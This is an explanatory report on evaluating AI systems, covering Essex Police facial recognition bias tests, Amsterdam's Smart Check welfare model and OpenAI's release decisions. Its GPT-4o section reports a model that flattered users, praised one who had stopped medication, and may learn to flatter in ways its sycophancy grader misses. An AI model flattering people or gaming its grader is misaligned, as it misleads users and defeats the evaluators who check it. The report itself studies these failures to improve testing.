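Essex Police, in the east of England, commissioned tests of its facial recognition system on different groups of people, but only after it had started using the system. Since August 2024 the force has deployed vans whose cameras scan passing crowds and compare each face with a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing or at risk. The software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, gives each possible match a score and alerts an officer if the score is 55 or more.

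Before Essex Police began using live facial recognition, its supplier provided results from two American tests, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). The force also ran its own two-day trial in July 2024, using officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false matches at a cut-off of 45. But Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that an earlier version of the assessment took a recommended cut-off from a test of a different company's software. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the American standards institute cited by Corsight held no information to support the company's figures.

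In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 paid actors walk past police vans in use in Chelmsford. At the force's cut-off of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and it identified Black people more often than white people by about 10 percentage points.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the software on video of 401 people, recorded in 2022 during police deployments. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the system identified 89 percent of those on the watchlist. The rate was 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

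The two tests' results on race are closer than this suggests. "Not statistically significant" means that chance could have produced the gap, and with only 51 Black men and 86 white men, chance could produce quite a large one. If each man counts as a single trial, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in white men's favour to 18 points in Black men's favour. The 10-point gap from Cambridge is well within that range. Both tests found a gap in the same direction, and the laboratory's result is weak evidence that the software treats the groups equally.

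Test conditions probably account for some of the bigger difference, between 50.7 and 89 percent. The laboratory used photographs taken in even light against a plain background, and video from bright, sunny days. Even within its own test, the rate varied significantly in statistical terms, from 84 percent on Oxford Street to 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus, both in central London. For a force in Essex, the test with its own vans in Chelmsford is the better guide to how many wanted people it will find.

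It is debatable whether finding wanted Black people more often than other wanted people is unfair. Everyone on the list is there for a reason, and the laboratory considers a false alert generally worse for the person concerned than a missed match. But if two people are wanted for the same offence and the cameras are more likely to identify the Black person, the police are enforcing the law unequally, even if every arrest is correct.

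False alerts were rare in both tests, so it is hard to compare them between groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people wrongly identified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If everyone in the sample were equally likely to be wrongly identified, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. This is a reason to test more people, but six errors are too few to establish whether the system wrongly identifies Black people more often. Essex Police's published summary, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), is too reassuring in stating that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

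The force paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, and its documents give different reasons. The equality assessment links the pause to three false alerts in nine days, one of them caused by a tiny, low-quality picture that the system should have rejected. The later summary attributes it to the Cambridge results. Both probably contributed. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, refers to "potential accuracy and bias risks", which would cover either.

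Deployments resumed in April 2026, with the cut-off still at 55. Corsight has since announced 22 deployments that scanned 353,000 faces and produced no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. These figures are good evidence that false alerts are rare, but they don't measure how often the cameras missed people on the watchlists. The force also says its past alerts and arrests show no disparity between groups. But it doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, and it can't know which of them walked past unrecognised. Only another test with people whose identities are known in advance would show whether the gap has closed.

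A police force also can't assume that another product will have the same bias. The UK's national police database has a different kind of search, which compares a suspect's picture with stored custody photographs. This search misidentified Black and Asian people and women more often than white men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

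### The least a buyer should do

A buyer should test on its own cases, taken in the order they arrived rather than picked out by hand. The sample has to include people whom the old process would have ignored, or the test will repeat that process's blind spots. Its size depends on the number of real cases. If a system catches a share s of n real cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is roughly:

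1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

At a sensitivity of 60 percent, 100 cases give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and 400 cases give about 5. I would treat 400 as the minimum for an overall figure, and use more if a missed case could kill somebody.

The test cases should be recent, and later than any data the supplier used to build or adjust the model. Otherwise the model may reproduce answers from that data. A full year of cases is best, because it covers seasonal illnesses and changes of staff. The tester should use only the information that was available when the system produced each score, and should report separately how well the system did before staff had acted. If the supplier changes the model, or the buyer starts to serve different people, the old result no longer applies and the buyer has to test again.

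Testing by group takes far more cases than most buyers expect. Wong and colleagues' sample from Michigan covered four months at a large hospital, and some groups in it were still very small:

| Group at Michigan | Sepsis cases | Margin of error at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 1,078 | 3 points |
| Black patients | 137 | 8 points |
| Hispanic patients | 45 | 14 points |
| Asian patients | 32 | 17 points |

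A hospital with these numbers could miss a serious failure among its Asian patients. At the same rate, it would take about a year to collect 400 Black patients with sepsis and more than four years to collect 400 Asian patients. Finding no difference between groups means little if the test could only have detected a huge one, so the buyer should decide in advance which groups matter most and how large a gap it needs to be able to detect, and publish the margins along with the results.

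Small buyers can also combine their results. The four health systems in the sepsis study each ran the same analysis on their own patients and shared only the results, not patient records. Independent hospitals, which test much less than those in hospital groups, could do the same. Each should still check its own figures, because a combined result can hide poor performance at one hospital, just as an overall figure can hide poor performance for one group of patients.

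Somebody other than the supplier should run the test, preferably from outside the team that chose the product. The buyer doesn't have to hire an expensive outside firm. The Michigan researchers worked for the university whose hospital used the sepsis model, and they still published a result that was embarrassing for it. They needed access to the scores, the patients' outcomes and the time at which staff had acted. Before signing, while it has much more bargaining power, a buyer should make sure the contract gives it all the scores, including those below the cut-off, and the right to publish what it finds.

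## Running a live trial before relying on the system

Stored records can show how often a system would have been right. But because they date from before anyone used the system, they can't show whether anyone will use it, how staff will respond to its outputs, or whether the people affected will be better off. To learn these things, an organisation has to try the system live on a small scale.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with sepsis and its model flags 60 of them. Doctors have already noticed the sepsis in 35 of the 60. Nurses act on the alert for 15 of the other 25 and dismiss it for 10, perhaps because most of that day's alerts were false. The model has changed the care of 15 patients, some of whom would have recovered anyway. A careful test on stored records can establish how many patients the model flags and how many of those cases doctors had already noticed, but not how nurses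 will respond to real alerts or how much earlier treatment will help.

### Tools that patients ignored

In 2025, the hospital group Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "virtual care navigator" meant to guide patients to the right kind of care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90 percent of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available.

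The hospital could probably have caught the bad advice before launch by describing a few hundred past cases to the tool and asking nurses to judge its suggestions. That test could not have shown that few patients would use the tool. A survey might have helped a little, but saying you would use an app is much easier than opening an unfamiliar one while holding a sick child. Low use also makes other faults harder to find. With 100 users a month, a fault that affects one user in 1,000 would appear about once every ten months.

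*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reported in November that health-system technology chiefs were dropping tools that patients had ignored or that Epic, the records vendor, had made redundant. Examples included Baptist Health's navigator and AI fall cameras at Renown, another health system. An accuracy test also can't show redundancy, because a tool can work well and still be pointless if the software that staff already have open does the same job.

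A tool that few people use at first may still succeed. John Muir Health in California kept several AI projects despite poor adoption and disappointing pilot results, because the vendors were improving them and, as its chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review, adoption takes time. Waiting is reasonable for a few months, but a hospital can justify continuing almost any pilot this way unless it decides beforehand how long to wait and how many patients would be enough. An executive quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *How Are CMIOs Assessing ROI of AI Projects?* said it had been hard in 2025 to justify expanding pilots that lacked a clear evaluation framework. She recommended defining success at the start, for instance as fewer missed appointments.

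### Three forms of live trial

The table lists the main forms of live trial, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of trial | What staff do with the outputs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing; the system only records them | Accuracy on current cases, number of flags, faults in the data feed | Whether anyone would act on a flag |
| Live pilot | Use them on a limited number of cases | Level of use, workload, staff's response | Whether the system caused any change in results |
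| Randomised comparison | Use them on cases, or in teams, picked by chance | Whether the system changed results, and by how much | Rare faults, and results in other places |

A shadow run can reveal problems that don't show up in stored records. A blood sample taken at 9:00 may carry that time in the archive even though the result didn't reach the system until 11:00. Shadow mode also measures accuracy better than live use, because staff who can't see a prediction can't act on it to prevent the outcome. But somebody still has to check a sample of the cases the system didn't flag to estimate how many it missed.

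It is hard to know what to compare a live pilot with. If investigators found errors in 45 percent of cases last year and 50 percent during the pilot, the system may have helped, or the city may have changed its application form. Pilots also tend to have keen staff and extra support. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why digital health initiatives fail*, John Gachago of Parrish Healthcare in Florida describes pilots that showed promise but had less effect in full use, partly because clinicians did not fully trust the tools.

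A randomised comparison avoids the problem by assigning the system at random, so that the groups differ only in the system and by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance could produce. The hospital has to choose whether to randomise individual patients or whole wards. If a nurse sees alerts for only half of her patients, she may start watching the others differently too. Randomising wards prevents this but takes more patients, because wards already differ from one another.

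Even the simpler version can be slow. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 20 to 17 percent, a hospital would need about 2,600 patients with sepsis in each group. The Michigan hospital that tested Epic's first sepsis model had 2,552 such stays in ten months, so it would need about 20 months. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). That seems too pessimistic about testing accuracy, since Wong and colleagues later did so at four health systems, but they didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

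For systems that sort applications, a city can use a cheaper design that needs far fewer investigations than a trial with two separate groups. The model and a caseworker each label every application without seeing the other's answer. Where they agree, the applicant would be treated the same way under either method, so only the disagreements can show which is better. Investigators then check a random sample of the applications that only the model or only the caseworker flagged, without knowing which.

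### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, in something close to a shadow run and then in a live pilot. In the city, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

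The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

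The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from each input and sometimes from pairs of inputs. Staff can therefore see what raised an applicant's score. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set it to flag any application that scored above 0.56.

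### Four measures of the same bias

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version on applications from the previous year, and experts rechecked its flags. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city checked its caseworkers in the same way as the model, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch citizens, the opposite of the model's pattern.

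Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures, using figures for the first version that the city calculated at the reporters' request:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
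| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The measures favor different groups because the base rates differ. The table implies that about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, so flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right. But the non-Dutch group also had fewer people with nothing to investigate, and the model flagged a larger share of them.

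The city decided to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The measure it chose has a weakness, which follows from a simple formula, where b is the base rate:

false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − b)

Cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 percent would have made the two groups equal on the city's measure. But the figure that matters to an applicant with nothing to investigate is the false positive rate, their chance of being flagged, and it would still have been 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones.

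The city's choice does have a practical advantage, because it requires checking only the applications the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict between measures by treating it as a mathematical certainty. If base rates differ between groups, a model that makes any false positives can't be equal on all four measures, but a more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps at once. A good result on one measure also doesn't establish whether a system is lawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

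### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being judged worth investigating. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the change made the model less likely to rely on inputs that correlated with nationality.

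The correction worked on stored data. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the city's internal tests showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model had also already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

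Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas, worse off. Such bias is hard to rule out by testing because five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so even 1,600 applications would average only 50 per combination.

### The live pilot

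Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as the start. The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate.

According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third decided whether to reject it. Staff had training and written instructions to stop them from trusting the model too readily. They could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

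Reporters who examined the results found that the model had sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly more likely to find real problems. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The city gives a more favourable account. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

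The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because the pilot had no proper comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both descriptions may be partly true, since staff did check the flagged applications. But someone who knows the model has flagged an application isn't judging it independently. Any comparison with the old method therefore has to use data from earlier months, when the applicants may have been different.

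The city's word "inconclusive" may also be fair. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher would mean 12.2 percent of the women. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 3 points either way, so there might be no real gap at all. An 80 percent chance of detecting one that size would take about 6,400 applications, four times as many as the pilot had. (If wrong flags were more common than this, fewer applications would do.)

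Problem cases were much more common in the training files than among welfare recipients at large, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants and led to the extra investigations. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The city had fitted its correction to old investigation files, and if nationality mattered less among new applicants, the correction would have gone too far. The staff who judged the flags may also have affected the result, since the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating involved subjective interpretation. If staff cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than others, flags on those groups would more often count as wrong, whether they came from the model or from a caseworker. That would fit the pattern in the caseworkers' own mistakes.

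### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Council members backed the decision the following April.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, agreed that the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. But he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. This was a sensible length of time, because if the pilot handled 1,600 applications in three months, a year would have brought about 6,400.

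The city could have gone back to shadow mode instead of stopping or exposing another 6,400 people to a model it no longer trusted. Caseworkers would have made the decisions while the city recorded the model's scores without using them. Experts could then have rechecked a sample of the applications on paper, as they did in 2022. A paper check finds less than a home visit, but it would have shown whether the bias was real without sending investigators to anyone's home. The project would have needed more money, though, after losing most of its political support.

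### Whether the city should have tried

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, heard about the plan for Smart Check in autumn 2021. The following March it advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The city took some of the council's advice and dropped age and other inputs from the model, but it went ahead.

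The council's point about proportion is good, but the old process had the same problem, since caseworkers already looked through every application for signs of trouble. Anke van der Vliet, who had served on the council for years, told reporters that its members had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

De Zwart objected to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, and thought no amount of testing could make it legitimate. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and hadn't been shown to be needed. Amnesty International's *Briefing algoritmebeleid* (2023) claims more broadly that it is virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

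Amnesty may be right about that, but it is probably just as true of caseworkers. When the pilot ended, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back was also a decision, though people didn't treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. These are strong arguments for correcting the caseworkers' bias, but weaker ones for Smart Check, since the pilot didn't clearly show that it was any better.

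De Koning defended the attempt by saying that the city had set out to test whether the model worked instead of assuming that it did. The record supports him. Amsterdam found the first bias before it could harm any applicant and ended the pilot within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for four years. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. The projected savings, if real, would have covered that in about three months, so the attempt was a fairly cheap way to learn that they weren't assured.

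The pilot may not have needed to put applicants at risk to find this out. Shadow mode could have revealed the excess of flags, and perhaps the bias, before anyone was investigated because of the model. Live use was needed only to learn how staff responded to the flags, and the pilot's design made that hard to measure. Elected councillors also had little say. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had first planned to start the pilot, and felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. Afterwards, she and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

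Bodaar, who had supported the project, now says the city won't use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city has not given up algorithms in general. In October 2023, a month before the pilot was cancelled, it wrote that giving them up would be neither possible nor desirable, and gave the example of cars that scan for unpaid parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The parking system is much easier to test because its results can be checked against payment records, whereas whether a welfare application deserves investigation is a matter of opinion.

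De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistaken flag would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. The city could also run a randomised trial at little risk. It could write to a random half of the people the model flagged, compare how many people in each half went on to receive benefits, and then write to the other half after the trial.

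## Deciding on release when the results disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI got conflicting results when it tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in offline tests and in a trial with real users, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it four days later.

### The GPT-4o update

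The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT responded with praise. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare replies like this could reach many people.

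OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had little reason to be wary.

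OpenAI published its long account on 2 May, which makes the decision unusually easy to follow, though only from the company's side.

### What each stage of the review could detect

The update went through four main kinds of check.

| Stage | What it could detect | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test sets | Worse answers in maths, coding or chat, and any behaviour the questions cover | Generally good |
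| Expert spot checks | Odd behaviour that nobody has written a test for | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly help given to people with malicious aims | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Small user trial | Whether people like the new model and keep using it | Users seemed to like it |

A fixed set of test questions can reveal a fault only if some of the questions bring it out. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

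The safety tests were launch-blocking, meaning OpenAI could not release a model that failed them. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon, but a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it mostly used those results to track progress, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped a release.

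The spot checks, in which experienced model designers talk to the new model and judge how it behaves, came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not name it as the fault, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Good quantitative results can easily outweigh a concern like that in a release decision.

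In the user trial, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. These were real conversations, so some probably contained the fault, but OpenAI could not detect it from the ratings, preferences and usage it looked at.

Sycophancy was a known problem, and OpenAI could have used an existing test for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to two public collections of sycophancy test questions, and to a 2023 study in which Anthropic found that models trained to predict human preferences often scored a convincing, flattering answer above a more accurate one.

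### A fault that training and testing both rewarded

The user trial had a more specific weakness, which came from how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

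Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The scores and weights below are invented.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Raising the weight on thumbs ratings above 37.5 percent makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the honest one, even though the main reward for each answer stays the same.

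OpenAI then judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. On thumbs ratings alone, the flattering answer wins 9 to 4. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to earn more of it in a trial, so the good result showed that the training had worked as designed but gave very little evidence about whether the answers were good. A bigger trial would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

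Any measure used as a training reward has this problem when it is also used as a release test. The release decision needs at least one measure that training didn't use. For sycophancy, OpenAI could have had people other than the user read the conversations and mark whether the advice was sound.

The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, also blamed the system prompt that the update launched with, according to Georgetown Law. But the trial would have been a poor test for sycophancy whatever the cause.

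### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI conceded that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

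This was a considerable change, because OpenAI would probably have held back the April update if it had applied the new policy firmly. But the company did not specify how serious a concern had to be to stop a release, or who would decide. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. The public also didn't know who had approved the April update, or what result it had needed for approval.

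The restored version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT with an adjusted system prompt. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and presented its faster version, gpt-5-main, as GPT-4o's successor.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a published report of the model's safety tests, includes a test for sycophancy. On a set of stored conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In an early trial on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o rather than the April update OpenAI had withdrawn, so it doesn't show how sycophantic that update was.

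The April review had lacked this kind of evidence, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this worry and argues that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their realising, which would be more dangerous, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a big improvement in the short term. The results from real conversations are better evidence because users wrote the prompts, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too. It would help if people who had no part in the training marked a sample by hand.

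OpenAI then widened its tests to related harms. For an October 2025 update, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test set on emotional reliance. It reported 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the behavior it wanted.

By August 2026 OpenAI had another set of results that disagreed. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for new ChatGPT models, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results. The card does cover tests in which simulated users try to draw out a bad reply over a long conversation. The table gives the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies, for the previous default model and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the new models.

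| Topic | June 2026 model | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI built these conversations to be difficult, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Only the rise for self-harm was statistically significant. In a trial with real users, the company saw no increase in bad replies on any of the three topics. It released the model and committed to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

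OpenAI had a better reason to trust its trial than in 2025, because this time it had looked for bad replies instead of asking whether people liked the replies. Sol also did better on the self-harm test than the May version of ChatGPT's default model, which had failed in 14.8 percent of replies. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's use, so a trial can easily miss a change in how often the model fails in them. If the old model fails in 1 percent of these conversations and the new one in 3 percent, and each has 100 of them during a trial, there is about a 22 percent chance that the new model will have no more failures than the old one. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its trial in the section on these results, so readers can't judge how reassuring "no increase" should be.

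OpenAI added an earlier barrier for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before its staff could widely use Astra as a coding agent. A period of restricted use followed. The earlier barrier makes sense because an agent can do damage inside the company before any customer has access to it.

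### When to hold a release on a suspicion

The difficult part of OpenAI's 2025 promise is blocking a launch over something nobody has measured. If one uneasy tester can stop a release, the company will reject good updates over matters of taste. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all meant to change its personality and helpfulness, and some tester probably disliked at least one of them. But if the company ignores every vague concern, it can catch only the faults that somebody foresaw.

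An invented example shows how much weight testers' concerns deserve. Suppose 10 in every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. They will be uneasy about 6 faulty updates and 18 sound ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a one-in-four chance of having a serious fault. That is too weak a reason to cancel the update, but a very good reason to examine it more closely.

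If people enjoy the fault, faulty updates may do well in user trials more often than sound ones, say 90 percent of the time compared with 70 percent. Of the updates that worried the testers, about 5.4 faulty ones and 12.6 sound ones will then have a good trial. The chance of a fault after a good trial is 5.4 ÷ 18, or 30 percent, which is higher than before the trial. OpenAI treated its users' approval as a reason to overrule the testers, but for this fault it was no reason to do so, and perhaps a small reason to take them more seriously.

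The obvious step here is to wait a few days and build the missing test. A team could write 200 messages in which somebody proposes a bad plan or states something false, send them to the old and new models, and have people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the old model endorses 10 percent of the bad plans and the new one 20 percent, 200 messages give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Public test sets would have made this faster. OpenAI expected people to hardly notice the April update, so a week's delay would have done the company very little harm.

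OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach that level and had strengthened its protections. People can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI should have released Astra, but it made the decision knowing how capable the model was in cyberattacks.

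Delay does more harm when an update fixes something urgent. If the April update had also closed a security hole, waiting a week could have exposed users to attack. The developers could then release the security fix separately, which is a good reason not to bundle unrelated changes.

A company can keep a hold from becoming an arbitrary veto by limiting how long it lasts and setting conditions for starting one. For instance, any two testers could stop a release for five working days if they hand over the conversations that worried them and describe what they think is wrong. The hold would end automatically unless the new test found a fault or the person in charge extended it, so testers with unusual tastes could delay the release by a week at most. Describing the fault also helps whoever writes the test, since "it agrees with everything I tell it" is much easier to check than "it feels off".

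One named person should make the final decision, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. That person should write down which result they are setting aside, why, and what they would expect to see after release if they were wrong. In April 2025 the note might have read, "Testers are uneasy, but users gave the model more thumbs-up." A reader who knew that the training had rewarded thumbs-up might have spotted the problem. After a few years of such notes, the company could check how often its testers' suspicions had been right and replace invented percentages like the ones above with measured ones.

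Releasing to a small share of users first is a limited safeguard. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people. A group of volunteers would be smaller, but volunteers are probably more enthusiastic than most users and less likely to be in distress. If the company judges their experience by thumbs ratings, it will make the same mistake on a smaller group. An early release helps only if somebody reads the conversations or measures something other than approval.

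### Anthropic's pause on releases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has held back releases because its safeguards were not good enough. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing AI development enough to make it safe. He disclosed there that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, and had pushed back some launches. It did so because its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch people using a model for purposes such as cyberattacks, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

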